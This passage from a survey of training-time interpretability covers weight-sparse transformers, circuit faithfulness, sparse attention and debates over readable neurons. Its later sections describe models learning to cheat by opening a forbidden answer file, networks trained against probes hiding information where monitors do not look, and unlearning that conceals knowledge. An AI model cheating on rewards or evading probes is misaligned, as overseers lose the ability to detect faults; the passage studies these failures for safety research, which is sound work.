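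In one demonstration, Clarity described a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. Plant and Guo conclude that one can be more confident about using the chatbot in hiring. A single example doesn't support that conclusion, since a model can avoid gendered words and still rate men and women differently. Users also couldn't tell from the name "Person-Role Nouns" that suppressing the concept would change how the model treats gender.

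## Networks with most connections removed, 2023 to 2026

A neuron with three incoming weights is easier to trace than one with 2,000, because its information can come from only three places. Researchers usually produced such neurons by pruning, which means removing weights from a trained network. Räuker and colleagues cite work that reduced the number of weights almost a hundredfold with little loss of performance.

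The evidence that removing connections makes individual neurons more interpretable was mixed. The survey cites the study that dissected pruned networks and found their neurons no clearer, and one on sparse attention that also found no evidence of more interpretable neurons. A third study found that the neurons left after compression were more interpretable. One likely reason for the failures is that pruning happens after the neurons have learned what to detect. If a neuron detects both cats and cars through ten strong weights, it still detects both after its ninety weak ones are removed. More recent work limits the connections during training, when what the neurons detect can still change.

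### Charging connections by their length

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) took an idea from brains, where long connections are expensive. In *Seeing is Believing*, they give every neuron a position in space and add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × Σ (length of connection × |weight|)

The penalty on a weight of 0.5 is 0.5λ if the two neurons it connects are one unit apart and 2λ if they are four units apart. An ordinary penalty on absolute weights would be the same in both cases. Training with the distance-based penalty therefore removes weak connections and favours short ones, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together.

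Gradient descent can shrink the weight of a long connection but can't move a neuron, so the method also swaps the positions of two neurons in the same layer when this lowers the penalty. Each neuron keeps its weights when it moves, so the swap doesn't change the function the network computes.

On tasks far simpler than predicting text, such as computing mathematical formulas, the trained networks separated into modules visible in a drawing of the network. This helps a person decide where to look, but the penalty doesn't require each neuron to have only one meaning.

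### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformer language models on Python code, with nearly all of the models' weights at zero. Most of the models had eight layers and represented each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, which the paper calls channels.

After every training step, the method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two of four weights, (0.9, -0.6, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.9, -0.6, 0, 0). Training still computes a gradient for the weights at zero, so a later update might produce (0.9, -0.3, 0.4, 0). The method would then keep the third weight and set the second to zero. Training starts with all the weights, and the number kept falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models,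 about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

This discourages superposition. Suppose a neuron detects an opening quote and three later neurons use that information. Sending the feature through one channel takes one weight to write and three to read. Spreading it over four channels takes four weights to write and twelve to read. An ordinary network has all these weights anyway, but in a sparse network the extra weights leave fewer for other computations. Barez and colleagues see such constraints on the whole network as a response to a problem with softmax linear units, where a later step reintroduced the hidden features.

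At most points inside a layer, the models pass on only the quarter of activations with the largest magnitudes. Gao and colleagues found that some restriction of activations helps, but that too much worsens the trade-off between performance and circuit size. They also gave the models one dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. A person can read this table directly, and with it, the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

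### Circuits for Python code

To compare sparse and ordinary models, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=".

For each task, the team then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a token's list. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. So a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another counts as three nodes and two edges.

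The search learns a switch for each node by reducing

task loss + coefficient × number of nodes kept

Researchers switch off a node by setting its output for every token to its average over the training data instead of zero, which they call mean ablation. The node then can't carry information about the text, but later layers still receive a typical value. The circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

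Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The equal loss matters because a worse model might have smaller circuits just by doing less. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, in that switching off only the circuits' nodes severely impaired performance.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the models worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better models, probably because each nonzero weight could go in more places. More training data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

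The team also tested whether nodes could work as on-off switches. If they can, an explanation doesn't have to account for how strongly each node responds. By this measure, allowing more nonzero weights generally made the models easier to interpret, which is the opposite of the result for circuit size. Wider models tended to do better on both measures.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these probably show the method at its best.

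The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It begins with two neurons in the model's earliest neuron layer:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quote | Positive | Negative |

An attention head in a later layer then copies the opening quote's type to the end of the string. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and copies values mostly from the best matches. In this head, the quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value. The query is always positive, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening quote. It copies a positive number if that quote was double and a negative number if it was single, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

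The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of its nodes had a single meaning across all the training data. The team still thinks someone could have found this circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task.

The bracket counter decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends almost equally to all the tokens so far, so it averages the detector's output over them and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth. A head two layers later makes the model close two brackets if the depth is above a threshold.

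An average is a poor way to count, as an example shows. Suppose that each opening bracket counts as 1 and that the threshold is 0.15:

| Code so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Brackets closed | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |

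The team used the circuit to predict both kinds of error, and the model made them. On long nested lists, the complete model closed too few brackets, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. These successful predictions are much better evidence than the circuit's size, because they concerned inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

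The bracket counter is also messier than the circuit for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out other components with 1,217 more edges. The team removed some parts that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. They warn that this step can hide superposition if used carelessly. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without first choosing a task.

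The remaining circuit tracks the type of a variable called "current". When the code sets the variable, one attention head copies its name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears later, another head attends to the token carrying that name and copies the type from it. This is a recognisable algorithm, although the team calls the circuit only partially interpretable.

### Bridges to ordinary models

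Nobody uses these sparse models for practical work, so they would be more useful if they could help researchers understand ordinary models. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with a bridge between the two before every attention layer and every neuron layer. One part of each bridge translates the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates them back.

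Training also runs hybrids of the two models, because small differences that remain after matching activations at each layer could still affect the next-token prediction. A hybrid might run the first two layers of the ordinary model, pass the activations through a bridge, and finish in the sparse model, or the other way round. The loss penalizes differences between the hybrid's predictions and the ordinary model's.

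In one test, the team gave both models a string that began with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's channel for the quote type to the value it would have had for a single quote, then used the bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In another test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The ordinary model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less steeply.

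These two channels were hand-picked from models with four layers. They have counterparts that influence the ordinary model, but the ordinary model may compute the quote type differently, since the bridges only match the two models' activations and different calculations can give the same result.

### Whether pruned circuits are faithful

The search for a small circuit could also create a mechanism that the model never used. If the search can switch off any of thousands of nodes, it may find a combination in which the remaining nodes happen to give the right answers. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested for this with two-layer models trained on simple stories.

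The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. But Drori also ran the search on a nonsense task, in which a sentence had to continue with "is" if it contained a male name and "when" if it contained a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The larger circuit for the nonsense task is reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

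Some parts of the circuits also worked differently than they did in the complete model. One node responded positively to male names in the complete model, but negatively to female names in the circuit. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the complete model, but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit still worked because it kept only the value channels that respond to names, so the average over all tokens contained mostly information about the name.

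In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name's gender. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for the search, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. In a test on new sentences, the complete model was right 89% of the time when the names had opposite genders and 81% of the time when they had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. But many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss found a circuit that used the shortcut and was almost always wrong when the genders matched, so the circuit gave a clear but false explanation of the model.

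Part of the problem is the rescaling in layer normalisation. Suppose the complete model's final list has a length of 10, with 1 unit, or a tenth, pointing towards the right answer. A circuit might keep only half a unit, but if its list shrinks to a length of 2, the share rises to a quarter. Preventing the rescaling made circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it is not a complete solution.

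Drori set unused nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. He now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes to choose between "he" and "she". The criticism therefore doesn't apply directly to the circuits for Python. He also points out that it concerns the search rather than sparse training. For instance, the predictions about long lists came true in the complete model, which no search had altered. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is less certain, because it depends on what the search finds in both kinds of model.

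Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, two activations with the same claimed meaning must be interchangeable, and an irrelevant node must be able to take any value it normally takes without affecting the result. Mean ablation checks only one value per node. A commenter on Drori's post suggests an intermediate test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which unused nodes to switch off. This would make it easy to detect a circuit that works only because the missing parts cancel out.

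### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, also avoided the problem, by studying single weights instead of searching for a circuit. They asked whether a person could understand a single weight across all the text a model handles. They switched off only that weight and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short descriptions of when the weight matters, each as a small program. One description was that the current token is "import" or "from".

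To score a description, they switch the weight off everywhere except where the description is true, and then everywhere except where it is false. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight:

| Where the weight is on | Loss | Share of the damage undone |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.010 | 0% |
| Only where the description is true | 2.001 | 90% |
| Only where it is false | 2.009 | 10% |
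| Everywhere | 2.000 | 100% |

A description passes if using the weight only on tokens where the description is true undoes at least 75% of the damage, and using it only where the description is false undoes at most 25%. The description must also be true of no more than half of all tokens. If a description picked 40% of tokens at random, using the weight on those tokens would undo about 40% of the damage, so the description would fail.

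With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will pass by luck, so the researchers test the best one on new text. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, also requires that the score be confidently above what an uninterpretable weight would get. These are the results for weights that are not zero:

| Model | Training text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15% |
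| Sparse, from Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, from Drori | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | General text | 0.4% |

The two middle rows make the fairest comparison, since those models learned from the same stories. The study's abstracts give higher figures for sparse models. One version gives 12 to 31% of weights, and another gives 17 to 35%, compared with 5 to 9% for ordinary models. These figures seem to include weights whose descriptions might have passed by chance. The stricter measure lowers the rates for all the models, but far more for ordinary ones. When the researchers repeated the scoring on ten separate samples of text, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between a sparse model's weights was stable, compared with only 47% for Pythia.

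Examining weights individually can also reveal details that a neuron's activations don't show. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, but some of its nine incoming weights are for one-digit numbers and others are for two- or three-digit numbers. A weight in the circuit for closing strings was harder to describe. No description based only on the current token worked, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, but a description that also used up to eight earlier tokens did.

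Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the best network have no robust description. Some may have a meaning that a short program can't express, such as whether a word refers to a person. The rates also differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the descriptions, though the ranking of the networks stayed the same. The test covers only when a weight matters, so a person would still need to work out what the weight contributes in those cases.

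### Sparse attention

Researchers can also remove attention connections, the links through which one token reads from another. The model computes these links anew for each text, whereas its weights stay the same. In an ordinary attention head, every token reads at least a little from every earlier token, and the small amounts can matter.

In *SPARTAN*, Lei and colleagues (2024) argue that ignoring weak attention links after training is unsafe. They work on world models, which predict how the objects in a scene will change. If a ball's movement depends on only one other object, a model could give that object 30% of its attention and an irrelevant one 40%, and later layers could still use the right information. Keeping only the links above 35% would then discard the relevant link. Lei and colleagues therefore give each link a gate that is either fully open or fully closed, and penalise the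 number of open gates.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied this to existing language models. The gate between two tokens opens with a probability of

sigmoid(query · key)

where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A product of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and a product of -4 gives 2%. If the gate is open, the link works as usual, which means that the model can keep its original weights as a starting point.

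Here, training reduces the expected number of open gates on the condition that the loss stays at or below a target. It automatically puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the target and less when it is above, whereas most penalties need someone to choose their strength.

| Model | Length of texts | Original loss | Target loss | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
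| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. For OLMo, the change in loss slightly lowers the typical probability of the correct next token, from 10.5% to 10.1%. With 0.22% of its links open, GPT-2 has fewer than ten open links per head for a text of 64 tokens, so most tokens receive no information through a given head.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible for simple behaviours, such as repeating a sequence of letters. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. In GPT-2, the remaining heads showed a familiar copying pattern, in which each token attends to the token a fixed distance before it. The team ranked components by their individual effects instead of searching for the best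 combination, which makes the accidents that Drori found less likely. But they also tried two ways of switching off components and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

The team concludes that much of the computation in attention is redundant. It is redundant in the sense that the models can do nearly as well without it, but the additional training changed them. The original OLMo may well have used links that the new version has learned to do without, so a circuit in the sparse version is not necessarily a circuit in the original. The neuron layers and their weights also remain as dense as before, so we can know that a head copies something from one token to another without knowing what it copies.

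### Scale and training cost

Researchers have applied sparse attention to models with as many as 7 billion parameters because the method starts from a trained model. Models with sparse weights are still much smaller, and Gao and colleagues could not scale theirs beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run.

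Graphics processors run networks with mostly zero weights inefficiently, even though multiplying by zero takes no work. These processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. One current type performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Nonzero weights scattered at random don't form blocks, so the hardware has to process mostly zeros or use its slower parts. Training takes further computation because it calculates gradients for the zero weights too, to decide which of them should return. Many neurons also stop responding to any input during training, so the computation spent on them is wasted.

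The team expects better software to help but thinks sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They suggest two uses that would not require equal efficiency. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model with bridges on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, so that it has to account for only that part of a large model. An online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

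Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, cite the cost of training sparse models as a reason to extract circuits by decomposing the weights of an ordinary model instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. They question whether neurons are as unsuitable as people had assumed. Their result doesn't show that each neuron is monosemantic, but it makes ordinary models a stronger baseline for judging sparse ones.

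## The argument over building interpretability in, 2019 to 2026

Few developers would pay a hundred times as much for a readable model if they had an alternative. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, who also worked on ProtoPNet and concept whitening, argued that they often have one, because a readable model can be just as accurate as an opaque one. Others doubt that this holds for large networks, and some now doubt that large networks need to be changed to make them interpretable.

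### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin's paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concerns decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as whether to grant bail. She argued that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group their case falls into.

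Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from a Florida county. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

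Rudin also expected accurate, readable models to exist because data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy. The larger that set of models, the more likely it is to include a readable one. She proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A short list of rules about single pixels or single numbers in a token's embedding would help nobody. For images, Rudin pointed to ProtoPNet, which came close to ordinary networks in accuracy. But a person can read only the last step of ProtoPNet, whereas they can read a list of rules in full. The paper has no comparable evidence about models that generate text.

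*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay on AI safety, argues for readable designs without assuming they are as accurate as other networks. If a network acquires a harmful goal, it does so during training, so the goal is already in place, possibly in a form that is hard to detect, by the time anyone applies a post hoc method. Constraints during training could influence which solution the network finds. This is a reason to try them early, but a constraint that makes neurons easier to interpret won't necessarily make harmful goals less likely or easier to detect.

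### The price of a readable design

Rudin's rule does not apply where the readable model performs worse. Räuker and colleagues note that developers may not adopt a design that reduces performance or requires more computing power if their competitors do without it. Gao and colleagues themselves doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. By their lower estimate, training costs a hundred times as much as usual, so a $10 million training run would cost $1 billion. Each answer would also cost more.

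Other designs lose much less performance, though often because they constrain the network less. Softmax linear units with layer normalisation lose almost none but let hidden features through, and Steerling-8B still has opaque transformer layers.

*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* gives arguments for and against the view that making a network interpretable substantially reduces its capability. Superposition lets a network store more than it otherwise could, so preventing it wastes capacity, perhaps most in the largest models because they have the most to represent. But the concepts that help a network predict the world may largely be ones people find meaningful, in which case an interpretable design would lose little. Developers could also constrain only the features that matter most for safety and let the rest share neurons, although someone would first have to know which features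 those are.

The essay adds that developers already accept some loss of capability from safety training. The comparison is only partly fair, because training on human feedback also made chatbots more pleasant to use, which gave developers a commercial reason to accept the loss. Developers would need a similar incentive to build interpretable models, or a rule that requires them to.

A readable model might be worth building even if nobody deployed it. Gao and colleagues used bridges to transfer two edits from a small sparse model to an ordinary one, so finding a mechanism in one may help researchers find its counterpart in the other. This works only for things the small model can do, so studying a model too weak to plan a deception won't reveal how a stronger one does it.

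*Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggests another use for a small readable model, as a controlled testbed for interpretability research. The design limits how many neurons can be active at once. A language model described each of 100 random neurons from the texts that activated that neuron most, then used the description to predict whether each of 20 new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time. The paper calls this 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies about 61% for the ordinary model. Guessing would give 50%, so the descriptions of the ordinary model's neurons helped very little.

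### Training on a network's internals

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use what researchers can read in a network to control what the network learns. The company first named this as a goal in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. In February 2026, its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out a programme for this, called "intentional design".

The essay's example is a text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire measures how strongly training pushes on each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model. It multiplies the feature's activation by the overlap between the feature's direction and the gradient, then averages the result over the text.

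Suppose that on one token the gradient is (0.4, 0.6). The maths feature has the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 2, and the pirate feature has the direction (0, 1) and an activation of 3. Multiplying each activation by the gradient along that feature's direction gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for maths and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for pirates, so the model learns more about pirates than about maths from this token. Someone who wants it to learn only the maths could set the second component of the gradient to zero.

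According to Goodfire, that fails in the long run. The text is still in a pirate's voice, so the model can still lower its loss by imitating one, and it eventually learns to do so using another direction. The company therefore wants methods that don't "fight" gradient descent. One of the methods that inspired it, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction to the model's activations during training. The model then already sounds like a pirate, so learning the habit lowers its loss less. After training, the developers stop adding the direction.

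The main objection is to training against probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's activations and detect, for example, whether it is making something up. Penalising the probe's signal can train the network to stop making things up, but it can also train the network to encode that information where the probe doesn't look. The developers would then still have the fault but no longer be able to detect it. Hubinger's gold coins and Heo and colleagues' manipulated heatmaps are earlier examples of this failure.

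Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the idea fail in this way. Its own version runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes an answer, the answer is fed to the copy, and the probe checks the copy's activations for signs of a made-up claim. Because the copy doesn't change, the model in training can affect the probe's result only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activations.

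The company says that this reduced made-up claims and kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe also still worked on the trained model itself, which is more surprising because the objection predicts that it would stop working. But the frozen copy acts more as a check on the text than as a constraint on the trained model's mechanism. The trained model could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy classifies as true, and the copy can't detect a motive that doesn't show in the text.

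Goodfire later used rewards from probes to discourage cheating. Harry Booth reported for TIME in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) that the researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. With ordinary rewards for correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says that adding a penalty based on a probe for this kind of behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. The technique also discouraged medical image classifiers from relying on misleading clues, the aim of Rieger and colleagues' penalty on skin photographs. The models were about 1/300th the size of the most capable ones, and larger models might be better at finding ways around a probe.

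*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These methods did not necessarily train against a probe, but they show that a model can satisfy a training objective while keeping what the objective was meant to eliminate.

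Some people in AI safety call any use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique", and several criticised Goodfire for investing in it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that such work had long been a normal part of safety research and that he had done some himself. He doesn't know whether using it in the most capable models would do more good than harm, but he thinks it could plausibly help a great deal, so it would be a mistake not to find out. He also expects little immediate danger, because developers would have to rebuild highly optimised training systems to use it.

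Taken literally, the ban would cover much of the work on component-level modification. Ross and colleagues trained on input gradients in 2017, and Zhang, Wu and Zhu trained on activation maps a year later. But nobody was relying on filters for object parts, such as cat ears, to reveal a deceptive model. The risk is greatest when developers train on a measure they also need as an independent check.

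Goodfire proposes using different methods for training a model and for checking it before release. Methods used in training must take little compute because they run constantly, while a check before release can be slow and thorough, perhaps with AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical, and that methods with a shared assumption can miss the same things. For example, sparse autoencoders and their relatives all assume that a model stores features in superposition.

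### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire. He helped write *Zoom In*, and he now argues that its main evidence for superposition was a mistake. His working hypothesis is that most neurons in ordinary networks are readable with modern tools.

Cammarata says that nothing in the network recovers the car signal that seemed to be hidden in dog neurons, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. He now explains the neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The neuron also responded to cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped.

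Cammarata attributes many of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows from one meaning into related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

His figures for language models are preliminary. A neuron in these models can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Counting by pole makes the result look better, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

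In 2023, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's interpretability scale, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). The network hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

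If Cammarata is right that ordinary neurons are already easy to understand, the case for modifying networks becomes much weaker. With softmax linear units, Monet and weight-sparse training, developers accept some drawback to get neurons that are easier to understand. They could instead study the model they deploy and wouldn't need a bridge from a smaller one.

His clearest experiment nevertheless supports changing components. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Designers had made these improvements to help deep layers learn, and interpretability was a side effect. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly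 interpretable. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. The experiment suggests that some modifications may improve both interpretability and performance.

### Responses and tests

One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update", and said it defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose post *I Can See Everything* (2026) collects the reactions, considers the work an important update but points out that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable.

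The definition matters because a determined reader can find a common theme in almost any mixture. The label has to predict something the reader hasn't yet seen. "V shape" does reasonably well, since Hindustan Times reports that the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A neuron in a large language model fired for "pr" and also for web addresses in base64. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words, a match that is hard to dismiss as a clever choice of label.

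Weak activations are harder to deal with. Cammarata says that including them tends to add related meanings to a neuron, and that the share of neurons with a single meaning depends on the cutoff used. The ratings of softmax linear units had the same weakness.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, tested how much the weak activations matter. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each pass, and the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.000, a rise of that size would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strongest 7.8% of these activations, though the rest have a small effect.

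The team also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. A judge model that saw only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the passages where it didn't fire were random text, so a neuron for the names of drugs would pass with the description "medicine". In a harder test, the judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching it off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

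Their 95% is higher than the 86.6% for *Sparse Transformer*, but the two figures come from different models, describers and tests. A much better test of what the modification adds would be to give Goodfire's agents a sparse model and an ordinary one with the same loss.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are the results for models without experts:

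| Family | Parameters, smallest and largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000, 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000, 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000, 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000, 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% instead of 37.9% in Gemma 3) but more neurons in total. A person who understood every neuron would still have 286,000 to consider for one token. The post also argues that Goodfire's figure looks better than it should because the test left out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. The post is the first under a pseudonym, and it measures how many neurons matter, not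 how readable they are. The group plans to test the 90% claim separately.

The same post suggests that neurons in mixtures of experts may look so specialised partly because of how the tokens are sorted before reaching them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, instead of the router, sorted the tokens into groups.

Other researchers make narrower claims than Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" for two inputs that have little in common, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it could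 add different concepts on different occasions.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the lists of numbers passed between layers but not in the neurons. She argues that the lists need compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, changing the activation function would help little, but codebooks and named concepts could still be useful because they act on those lists.

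In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used readable neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

Nanda's other concern is completeness. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Accurate descriptions of both neurons would not reveal the plan. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for such combinations automatically by grouping neurons that matter for the same prompts. In one case, the researchers removed all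 the neurons in six layers except for a group of six and four others that are always active, and this preserved most of the model's prediction. For many other prompts, the search found no such group, either because it missed one or because the model's computation involves too many neurons.
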